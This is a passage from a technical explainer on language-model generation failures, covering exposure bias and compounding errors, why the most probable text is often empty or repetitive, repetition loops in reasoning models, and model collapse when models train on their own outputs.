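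But agents often recover from errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered without help from 56.8% of later ones, including 76.0% of those of the same type as the first and 47.5% of the others. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports errors in 79% of Qwen3-8B's runs on one test of tool use and 96% on another, and found that the model did not consistently notice and correct them. So a formula that treats every error as fatal underestimates how well agents do, although treating later errors as independent of earlier ones overestimates how well they do after a mistake.

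### Exposure bias as imitation learning

Roboticists had studied the same problem before language models became common. In imitation learning, a program learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert met. A self-driving car trained this way may have few examples of how to steer back from the kerb, because a good driver rarely gets that close. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so exposure bias is the same problem in language models.

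Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the worst case in 2010. In their setup, a task has $T$ steps, and the imitator makes a mistake with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert would meet. If mistakes have no lasting effect, the expected total is $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the imitator in an unfamiliar situation and every later step is wrong too. Each of the $T$ steps can then start a failure that lasts up to $T$ steps, so the expected total is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the expected total is 0.1 mistakes in the first case and at most 10 in the second.

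Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied this analysis to the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. They gave it 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and let it continue each passage up to 512 tokens. They used another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, as a stand-in for the true source. They defined the error at each step as the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and compared the total error on generated text with the total on real text.

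The accumulated error grew nearly quadratically with length. It was 61% higher with greedy decoding than it would have been without accumulation, and 70% higher with beam search. The excess fell to 39% with ordinary sampling and 25% with sampling at a temperature of 1.2. The loss on real text had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per step on real text, but only 0.40 with the error per token during generation.

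These results support the idea that errors accumulate, but the effect is far smaller than the worst case. Over about 500 tokens, the quadratic bound would allow roughly 500 times the error expected without accumulation, but the measured error was less than double that amount. The fine-tuned GPT-2 also scores strange text imperfectly, since it too learned from real articles. Greedy decoding often produces repetition loops, which have separate causes.

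The earlier paper *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found less reason for concern. It compared the quality, diversity and consistency of continuations, and had people judge them. Models performed somewhat worse when generating from their own text, but the drop was limited and did not grow with the length of the prefix, and the models could often recover from a bad prefix.

### When log loss prevents errors from growing with length

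*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth isn't inevitable. The log losses of individual tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole document, so minimising them fits the model to whole sequences as well as single tokens.

Their simplest result concerns an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations, $R$ the highest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap in expected reward between expert and imitator is at most

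$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task does not appear in the result, which requires one of the candidates to match the expert exactly. The gap stays independent of length only if the total reward also has a fixed limit and the number of candidates does not grow with length. Sharing the same parameters across all positions, as transformers do, helps meet the last condition.

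The proof's central step is that a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whether the imitator or the expert is in control, because the imitator visits the same situations as the expert would until they first disagree. Ross and Bagnell's worst case requires errors to be spread thinly over many runs, so that each one ruins a different run, but log-loss training limits the share of runs that contain any error.

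Because human writers can continue the same text in many ways, the gap is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. If every step can add to the reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, whatever the training method.

The loss must also be extremely close to its floor. By Pinsker's inequality, a total KL divergence of 0.02 nats per document guarantees that the probability of any kind of output, such as a false answer, differs from its true value by at most 10 percentage points. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00002 nats per token, far too small a difference to see on a loss curve. A larger divergence removes this guarantee but does not rule out good writing.

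In Foster's experiments, the gap did not grow between 50 and 500 steps for a simulated walking figure or a video game, but it did for a small transformer that had to close sequences of brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder with length, and the weights in the expert network also grew larger. This fits the theory, but it also means the guarantee helps less with long texts that are harder to write than short ones.

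*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when no candidate model can match the data exactly. A simplified example shows how log loss can then favour the model that produces worse text. Suppose that 99% of documents contain only normal tokens and 1% contain only junk. The model is too simple to use earlier tokens to tell which kind of document it is processing, so it must assign junk the same probability at every position.

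| Probability of junk per token | Average loss on the choice between normal and junk (nats) | Outputs of 500 tokens without junk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.092 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.7% |

Training moves the model towards 1%, which gives the lowest loss. The loss falls by more than a third, while nearly every long output comes to contain some junk. The model with the higher loss is closer to the real source, where 99% of documents contain no junk. A transformer can use earlier tokens to recognise junk, so it would avoid this mistake, but the same thing can happen with any distinction a model can't track.

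Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, training with next-token log loss leads to an error relative to the best available model that grows at least in proportion to output length. Changing the per-token loss can't remove this growth. Methods that compare whole sequences can avoid it in principle, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do so in general, even for a simple class of models. The result is relevant to real models because a finite language model almost certainly can't represent all internet text exactly. It is unknown how much of their trouble with long outputs the result explains.

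### Neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently

Training also stops near the lowest loss rather than exactly at it. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) show how much this can matter. They trained networks to imitate an expert that controls Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. Each run of the simulation lasted up to 1,000 steps.

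The experiment made imitation as easy as possible. The imitator networks had 1,000 expert runs to learn from, the expert always acted the same way in the same situation, and the networks' design could represent the expert's behaviour. Their imitation loss on held-out expert runs fell smoothly. But when the networks controlled the figure themselves, their reward swung sharply throughout training, even between checkpoints a single update apart.

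The researchers tried 278 variations to find the cause. Changing the size or type of network did not stop the swings, nor did standard methods against overfitting. The swings continued even when every update used fresh expert runs, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause. Larger batches of examples and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced the swings, but made training slower or required more computation.

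The small errors appear to come from randomness in the training updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, estimates each update from a small random batch, so the parameters keep shifting slightly. The effect on any one action is negligible, but each action changes the situation in which the network chooses the next. Block and colleagues call this compounding gradient variance amplification.

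With such feedback, a deviation of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 1% per step reaches about 2 metres after 1,000 steps, while one that shrinks by 1% per step almost disappears. A slight change in the parameters can determine which happens, even though it hardly changes the imitation loss for a single step. Block and colleagues also construct a system in which the lost reward can grow exponentially with the number of steps while the imitation loss stays small.

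The most effective remedy was to average the weights, another name for the parameters, over recent updates. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after update $t$, the averaged version $\tilde\theta_t$ follows

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

A small $\gamma$ gives each new checkpoint little influence, so the random shifts largely cancel out. Training continues as before, and the developer uses the averaged weights to generate actions or text. Averaging reduced the swings in every setup tested and never made performance worse.

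The swings don't contradict Foster's later theorem. The theorem allows for imperfect training, but it sums the excess loss over a whole run. An excess of 0.001 per step comes to 1 over 1,000 steps, which can make the guarantee useless. Block's imitators also minimised the distance between their actions and the expert's, rather than log loss.

The language experiments support a weaker claim. Block and colleagues trained transformers with 270 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and used greedy decoding to compare the text that nearby checkpoints wrote. Given an opening in which a boy and a dog both wanted to play with a ball, the model at update 15,035 wrote that they fought over it, while at update 15,036 it wrote that they agreed to share it. Weight averaging made training more stable and gave the lowest held-out perplexity without the usual reduction in learning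 rate.

However, both continuations are coherent, and the researchers measured how much the outputs differed, not how good they were. The experiments therefore show that small updates can change a long text completely, but they don't show that neighbouring language-model checkpoints alternate between good and bad writing. A walker that falls earns no further reward, whereas a story can continue well in many ways. Mathematics and programming may be more like walking, since one wrong token can make the whole answer wrong. A developer can check whether quality varies between neighbouring checkpoints by scoring complete answers from several of them, with and without averaged weights.

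## Why is the most probable text often repetitive or empty?

Greedy decoding and beam search are meant to find probable text, and a model can also write badly when they succeed. The most probable text is often a phrase repeated without end, or no text at all, even though training raises the probability of human writing.

### Typical sequences and the most probable one

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result on every toss. But its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-23}$, so it almost never occurs. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about $10^{28}$ of them, so together they have a probability of 8%. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads have a total probability of about 97%.

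The most probable sequence is the mode of the distribution. Typical sequences have a negative log probability close to the entropy of the whole sequence, which is 67.3 nats for this coin. The mode has a much lower negative log probability, 51.1 nats.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that has learned it perfectly gives heads a probability of 60% at every toss, and no model can have a lower expected loss. Random sampling from this model produces runs that look like real ones, but greedy decoding always picks the more probable outcome, so 100 tosses come out as 100 heads.

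Human writing resembles a typical sample from a language model more than it resembles the model's most probable text. People regularly choose words other than the most predictable one. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) compared the negative log probability of each word in human text with the entropy of the model's prediction at that point, and the differences centred on roughly zero.

### Empty translations

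Researchers in machine translation knew that widening the beam could make translations worse, but they could not check every possible translation to find the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found it by discarding any partial translation that was already less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far, since each added token lowers the probability further.

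"On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors: Cat Got Your Tongue?" used exact search to find a transformer's most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, that translation was empty. Beam search, which kept ten partial translations at each step, missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences but scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Exact search scored 2.1, so the system worked only because beam search often failed to find the most probable translation.

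The mode was empty most often for long sentences, including almost all of those above 40 tokens. This happens because each added token lowers a translation's probability. If the best translation has an average token probability of 0.6, a 10-token translation has a probability of 0.6%, and a 40-token one about one in 750 million. An empty output with a probability of 0.01% is less likely than the short translation but far more likely than the long one.

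Setting a minimum length did not solve the problem, because many of the most probable translations were then just over the minimum. Requiring each translation to match the human translation's length worked better. On the part of the test set where this search was feasible, it scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search.

### Repetitive text and the likelihood trap

When a model continues text instead of translating it, the usual failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages it had not trained on and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule. They counted a passage as repetitive if the same phrase appeared at least three times in a row at its end. The perplexities below come from the same model.

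| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text far more predictable than human writing. Wider beams reduced repetition largely by making the passages shorter, and when the beam kept 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 often produced no text at all, as also happens in translation. Sampling from all tokens avoided loops, but the text was often incoherent.

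Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how text quality changes across the whole range of probabilities. They chose 100 continuations by the same size of GPT-2 and had 146 crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale. Quality rose with probability up to a log probability of −58, or about −1.9 per token, and then fell, a pattern they named the likelihood trap. Every continuation was 30 tokens long, so differences in length can't explain it.

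For one prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation about one of the players had a log probability of −74. A continuation that soon began to copy the prompt had a log probability of −14, making it about $10^{26}$ times as probable. But all the texts beyond the turning point together had less than 0.5% of the total probability, so random sampling rarely produces them.

The exact turning point depends on the model and the prompts, and each point on the curve is an average of only five continuations. Favouring probable text has problems besides the trap. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that favoured sequences with high total probability but rejected everything beyond the turning point, and it still did worse than ordinary token-by-token methods.

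### How a repetition loop builds up

A repetition loop can start with one ordinary sentence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied this in a 750-million-parameter transformer that they trained on Wikipedia articles, where only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. They gave the model a sentence repeated 100 times in a row and recorded how each token's probability changed from one copy to the next.

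When the sentence "I love oranges" appears a second time in a text, the model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love" than it did the first time. Xu and colleagues found such a rise for more than 90% of tokens after a single copy. The effect occurred even in sentences made of random words. With more copies, the probability kept rising until it levelled off.

In greedy decoding, the loop develops as follows:

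1. The model writes a sentence with a high probability, because the decoding rule always takes the top token.
2. That sentence is now in the context, which raises the probability of writing it again.
3. If its tokens reach the top of the ranking, greedy decoding repeats the sentence.
4. The second copy raises the probability of a third, and so on.

Repetition raised a sentence's probability more when the sentence was more probable to begin with, and greedy decoding produces such sentences. Random sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences and can leave a loop at any token. Greedy decoding repeats a 20-token sentence whether each token has a probability of 90% or 99%, while sampling repeats the whole sentence only 12% of the time at 90% and 82% of the time at 99%. Sampling therefore becomes less likely to escape a loop as repetition raises the token probabilities.

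Models also tend to repeat earlier words when predicting the next word of human text. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) used teacher forcing on Wikipedia articles and found that 62% of a transformer's top predictions had appeared in the preceding 128 words, compared with 49% of the words people wrote. Exposure bias can't explain this gap, because the model's context contained only human text.

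However, the comparison doesn't prove that the probabilities were wrong. Even a perfect model of the coin has heads as its top prediction every time, although only 60% of tosses are heads. Common words are more likely both to be the top prediction and to have appeared recently, so a perfect model of text could also show some of this gap.

### Is the decoding rule at fault?

Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious fault in the model. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) argued that the problem came more from searching for the most probable translation. Eikema and Aziz trained translation models for German, Sinhala and Nepali, each paired with English, and drew 1,000 random translations per sentence.

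On text like the training data, between 7% and 29% of sentences, depending on the language pair, had at least one empty translation among those sampled at random. For these sentences, an average of only 1.2 in 1,000 random translations were empty. The random translations also matched human ones fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search usually produced translations that were too short. So the models had learned much about translation that the most probable translation did not reflect.

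Eikema and Aziz recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses a translation that resembles many others the model might produce. Their version draws 30 translations at random from the model and returns the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. An empty translation scores badly because it resembles almost nothing else in the sample.

Across the test sets, this method averaged 28.8 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single random translation. For German and English, where training data were plentiful, beam search scored higher, at 37.1 compared with 34.4. The results show that a model can be useful even when its mode is bad, but the low score for single random translations shows that sampling alone isn't enough.

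### What truncated sampling repairs

Sampling from all tokens has a different problem, which Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, trace to the training loss. Because forward KL penalises a model for giving real text too little probability, training pushes the model to keep a little on almost every token. Hewitt and colleagues describe its prediction $q$ as a mixture of the true distribution $p$ and a nearly uniform one $u$:

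$$q(x) = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,u(x)$$

Each unsuitable token is extremely unlikely, but the risk of sampling one adds up over a long passage. Truncated sampling removes the least probable tokens at each step. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability.

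The methods differ in where they cut:

- The fixed number in top-k can be too small after "The", which thousands of words could follow, and too large where only one or two make sense.
- Nucleus sampling adapts the number, but it can cut good tokens when one token dominates. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96% after "Donald" at the start of a document, so nucleus sampling at 0.95 allows no other Donald.
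- Locally typical sampling keeps tokens whose negative log probability is closest to the entropy of the prediction. It can therefore remove even the most probable token.
- Epsilon sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability, such as 0.0003. It fails when thousands of words are suitable and each has a lower probability than that.
- Eta sampling lowers the threshold when the entropy $h$ is high. The threshold is the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha e^{-h}$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With $\varepsilon = 0.0009$ and $\alpha = 0.03$, it keeps all of 10,000 equally likely words, while epsilon sampling at 0.0009 would remove them all.

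In Hewitt's tests, people found long documents from eta sampling more plausible than those from earlier methods, and eta sampling was better at breaking out of repetition. Truncation can't prevent loops by itself, though. If it removes too many tokens, sampling becomes nearly greedy and can produce repetition, as it did with top-k at a temperature of 0.7.

### Changing the training loss

Welleck and colleagues attribute repetition to the training loss. Cross-entropy doesn't require the correct token to rank first, even though greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, and it doesn't correct exposure bias.

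Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving probability to tokens that the model should avoid. At position $t$, the loss becomes

$$-\log q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - q(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $C_t$ contains every earlier token in the passage except the correct next one. With $\alpha = 1$, an unwanted token with a probability of 10% adds 0.11 nats, while one with 90% adds 2.3. In a second version, the model writes its own continuations during training, and the penalty applies to tokens in any sequence that has already appeared.

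The table gives results on held-out Wikipedia articles. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicate another.

| Training | Perplexity | Repetition, greedy (%) | Repetition, beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 25.64 | 44.2 | 52.3 |
| Penalty on given text | 26.91 | 28.3 | 33.6 |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 25.42 | 13.7 | 1.9 |
| Both penalties | 26.72 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
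| Human text | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training with the penalty on the model's own text for only 1,500 updates removed most of the repetition but hardly changed perplexity. Two models can therefore have almost the same held-out loss and produce very different text. Hyperfitting also made greedy text less repetitive, even though held-out loss rose sharply.

With beam search, crowdworkers chose the model with both penalties over the ordinary one in 82% of comparisons. They chose it over the ordinary model with nucleus sampling in 59%, which was not statistically significant, but a small group of language researchers chose it in 83%.

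These results show that changing the loss can fix repetition, but they don't show that the ordinary loss caused it. A direct penalty on repetition should reduce it whatever the cause. The penalty can also discourage useful repetition, such as repeating a person's name in a biography.

Xu and colleagues developed DITTO to counter the feedback that makes a sentence more likely each time it is repeated. DITTO trains the model on artificial passages that repeat one sentence many times. The loss is lowest when each token's probability is a fixed fraction of its probability in the previous copy, so the model learns to make each further repetition less likely. The method reduced loops without raising perplexity, and because it penalises only repeated sentences, the model can still repeat names and common phrases.

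### Training data and architecture

Repetition in the training data is another possible cause. In 2023, Huayang Li and colleagues found that models repeat themselves more when their training text is more repetitive. If that is the main cause, the remedy is to remove or rewrite the repetitive text.

The most probable translation can be empty with recurrent and convolutional networks as well as transformers. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, this happened for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 51.8% with the standard transformer. With a larger, carefully tuned transformer, the rate was 25.8%.

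Finlayson and colleagues study the softmax bottleneck, a limit that affects unlikely tokens. A model computes the scores of tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't represent every distribution over them. Their sampling method uses this known source of error to identify tokens that must have a nonzero true probability, including some that a simple threshold would remove. It did better than threshold methods in both human and automatic evaluations when decoding was close to greedy.

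### Loops in reasoning models

Better training data and larger models had made severe loops less common, but the loops returned with reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

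With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions looped in 76% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while its teacher, the larger model whose solutions it trained on, looped in only 4%. A perfect copy would loop no more than its teacher, so the small model must have learned something incorrectly. It looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems but only 13% of its answers to the easiest.

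One explanation is that the next useful step in a solution is hard to learn, while repeating an earlier step is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the useful step with probability $1-p$ and repeats an earlier step with probability $p$. If the student can't distinguish the useful step from $n-1$ others, it minimizes cross-entropy by assigning probability $(1-p)/n$ to each of these $n$ steps and $p$ to repeating. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the useful step gets 14% and repeating gets 30%. Greedy decoding then repeats the earlier step every time, even though the teacher usually takes the useful one.

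Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on a puzzle with this structure, where it had to choose one of five paths from a junction. With greedy decoding, it solved 5.5% of the puzzles, fewer than the 20% it would have solved by choosing a path at random. In a version where the training examples sometimes included wrong paths, a temperature of 1 raised accuracy to 72%. But the solutions were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, so the higher temperature reduced the loops, but the model still hadn't learned the right path.

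Loops can also come from small errors that persist. In another version, the training examples showed random choices among the five paths, with a restart after each wrong one. The transformer gave the paths nearly even probabilities, but the same path usually stayed slightly ahead from one attempt to the next, and greedy decoding solved 44% of the puzzles. Sampling raised that to about 99%. Greedy decoding solved every puzzle when the training examples instead slightly favoured untried paths. OpenThinker3 behaved similarly on a real problem, where it reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the same mistake.

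*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Loops of repeated digits occurred in every kind of model and continued even at a temperature of 1. Loops of repeated statements occurred mainly in reasoning models, in up to 45% of answers, compared with less than 3% in models without reasoning training. Commercial models from 2025 did better, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each still looped in 5% to 7% of their answers.

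Duan and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model began repeating ideas before it repeated exact words, often after sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait". When the exact repetition started, entropy fell almost to zero. The model's internal state changed before that point, and they used this change to predict loops of statements, which could let a developer stop the loops early.

Duan and colleagues report no clear link between model size and loops, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different model families. In Duan's tests, the loop rate for Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. The rate for Qwen3 models stayed close to 30% from 8 billion to 32 billion. Size seems to help in some families, but the training method matters too.

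### Why a lower loss need not remove the trap

Even a perfect model can have a bad mode. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show this with an imaginary dataset of scientific abstracts. Suppose that each paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the dataset consists of ten bad texts, all equally common. A bad text is the mode whenever

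$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2^{100}}$$

A perfect model must give each bad text a higher probability than any single good one if $\varepsilon$, the share of abstracts that are bad, is above about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. One bad abstract in a trillion is more than enough, even though random sampling would then produce a bad text only once in a trillion attempts. If there were only 20 good texts, as for the translation of a very simple sentence, bad texts would have to make up more than a third of the data for this to happen.

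Other kinds of noise harm sampling instead. If writers misspell each word with 10% probability, a perfect model's 100-word stories contain ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. The mode has no misspellings, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for every word.

As expected, Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output of LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. For two versions fine-tuned on complete answers, the most probable output was empty for 16% and 7.7% of the instructions. The most probable output of a given length can be good even when the most probable output overall is bad. For a translation model and a story model, the most probable output of a given length was nearly always fluent if the length allowed a full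 sentence, though the search was feasible only up to 12 tokens.

Real models also have errors that more training could reduce, but correcting them barely lowers the loss. In the earlier translation example, the empty output had a probability of 0.01%. Reducing that to zero would lower the loss by only about 0.0001 nats per translation. Yet the probability would have to fall by a factor of about 75,000 before the best 40-token translation became more probable than the empty output.

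Loops have a similarly small effect on the average loss, because human text seldom repeats a whole sentence several times. Where it does, another repetition may well be the correct prediction. When Pipis and colleagues added endless loops to 0.1% of their training examples, the model's early predictions hardly changed, but once it had started to loop, the probability of continuing rose towards 100%. A model that predicts repetitive text more accurately will have a lower loss and be less likely to leave a loop.

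## What happens to a model trained on its own outputs?

In most of the cases so far, the source of the training text stayed the same. If the text instead comes from an earlier version of the model, it can become easier to predict with each round. Training loss then falls even as the model moves further from human writing.

In the simplest version of this loop, a developer trains a first model on human data, generates a dataset from it, trains a second model only on that dataset, and so on. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe three sources of error:

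- Finite samples. A generated dataset contains only some of what the model could produce, so rare outcomes can be missing by chance.
- Limited capacity. A single bell curve can't fit data with two separate peaks, however many examples there are. On its own, this error occurs only in the first generation, because later models can match a single bell curve exactly.
- Imperfect learning. The training method may favour some solutions over others, even with unlimited data and enough capacity.

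Each generation of models learns the previous generation's errors as if they were facts about the world, then adds its own. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the outputs hardly resemble the original data and usually vary much less. Their theorems assume that each dataset comes entirely from the latest model. The article originally misprinted this condition, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it.

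### How rare outcomes disappear

Suppose a model learns by counting, so that it gives each outcome a probability equal to its share of the dataset. If an outcome has probability $q$ and the model generates $M$ independent samples, the probability that the outcome is missing from all of them is

$$(1-q)^M$$

An outcome with probability $q = 0.01$ has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of being absent from $M = 100$ samples. If it is absent, a model that matches the sample frequencies gives it a probability of zero, so no later generation can recover it. A neural network gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a missing word can return in principle, but it seldom will.

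An outcome that survives the first generation can still disappear later, because its count changes at random each time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that an outcome with $\lambda$ occurrences in the original data is still present after $k$ generations with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. A more exact version of their formula gives these approximate values for rare words in a large corpus:

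| Occurrences in the original data | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 | Lost after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | 14% |

A word that is ten times as common therefore lasts roughly ten times as long.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, study the same process for the token that follows one fixed context. Let $n$ be the number of samples per generation, and let $D_m$ be the expected probability that two tokens drawn from the model at generation $m$ are different. Then

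$$D_m = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^m D_0$$

With 100 samples, this measure of variety falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 generations. Eventually only one token remains, and each token's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. In the earlier example, where writers continue a prefix with "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30%, 70% of runs would end with a model that always writes "rain" and the other 30% with a model that always writes "snow".

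The training loss at that prefix is then zero, down from 0.61 nats, because the next token in the training data is always the same. But the loss on human text is infinite, because the model gives one of the two words a probability of zero.

### Why the loss falls as the model gets worse

A normal distribution, or bell curve, shows how the two losses separate before the collapse is complete. In each generation, the model produces $n$ numbers from a normal distribution, and the next model takes its mean and variance from those numbers. As Suresh and colleagues write it, the variance changes according to

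$$\sigma_{k+1}^2 = \sigma_k^2\,\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

where $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is a chi-squared random number, which averages $n-1$. The variance is therefore multiplied by a factor that averages exactly 1, yet in a typical run it shrinks. This happens because the changes multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99% of the original.

With 100 samples, the logarithm of the factor averages about −0.0101. After 100 generations, the typical variance is about $1/e$, or 37%, of its starting value. Runs differ widely, and about a quarter end with more variance than they began with. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance tends to zero in the long run with probability 1.

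Suppose the original data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best possible loss on data from a normal distribution is its entropy, $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so when the variance falls to $1/e$, the best loss on the model's own data falls by 0.5 nats. On the original data, a model with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ has an expected loss of

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+\frac{1+\mu^2}{2v}$$

If the mean has stayed at 0, the first term also falls by 0.5, but the second rises from 0.5 to 1.36. The loss on the original data therefore rises by 0.36 nats.

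The mean also shifts, because the average of each sample differs slightly from the mean of the model that produced it. If the variance shrinks at the typical rate, the squared shift after 100 generations averages 0.63, which adds 0.86 nats.

| | Start | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the model | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Best loss on its own data | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Loss on original data, mean unchanged | 1.42 | 1.78 |
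| Loss on original data, typical shift of the mean | 1.42 | 2.64 |

In this example, training loss falls because the entropy of the training data falls, while the model diverges further from the original data. Held-out loss also falls if the held-out data come from the same generation as the training data. To detect the problem, a developer has to keep some of the original data for testing.

### Shrinking variance and a drifting mean

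Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the expected distance between the model and the original data grows without limit. They use the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions over single numbers, it is

$$(\mu_k-\mu_0)^2+(\sigma_k-\sigma_0)^2$$

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the drifting mean causes this divergence, even though the variance is vanishing. The first term, which measures the mean's drift, has an expected value of $k\sigma_0^2/n$ and grows with every generation, while the expected value of the second, which measures the change in spread, never exceeds $2\sigma_0^2$. The theorem therefore describes two kinds of damage, and the loss of rare cases doesn't cause the growing distance.

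Suresh and colleagues show, though, that in any single run the mean settles at a finite value because its steps shrink along with the variance. The expected distance still grows because, in a few increasingly rare runs, the variance gets very large and the mean moves very far.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* concludes that the drifting mean and the shrinking variance contribute equally to the loss of information. This is compatible with Schaeffer's point, because information loss and Wasserstein distance are different measures. In the first generation, with 100 samples, the errors in the mean and the variance each raise the expected loss on the original data by about 0.005 nats. In later generations, the same shift in the mean raises the loss more, because the loss divides the squared shift by the variance, which has shrunk.

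### How quickly collapse happens

If finite sampling is the only source of error, collapse can be extremely slow. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations before the variance collapses grows about in proportion to the number of samples per generation. With a million samples, the typical variance would take about a million generations to fall to $1/e$ of its starting value.

Seddik and colleagues are less reassuring about language, because the sample size that matters in their analysis is the number of times a particular context occurs, which can be small even in an enormous corpus. If a context occurs ten times in each dataset, the probability that two continuations differ falls by half in about seven generations. The variety of continuations after an unusual phrase may therefore disappear quickly, even while common words last a very long time. Neither calculation applies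 exactly to a neural network, which uses the same parameters for many contexts and can learn about one context from another.

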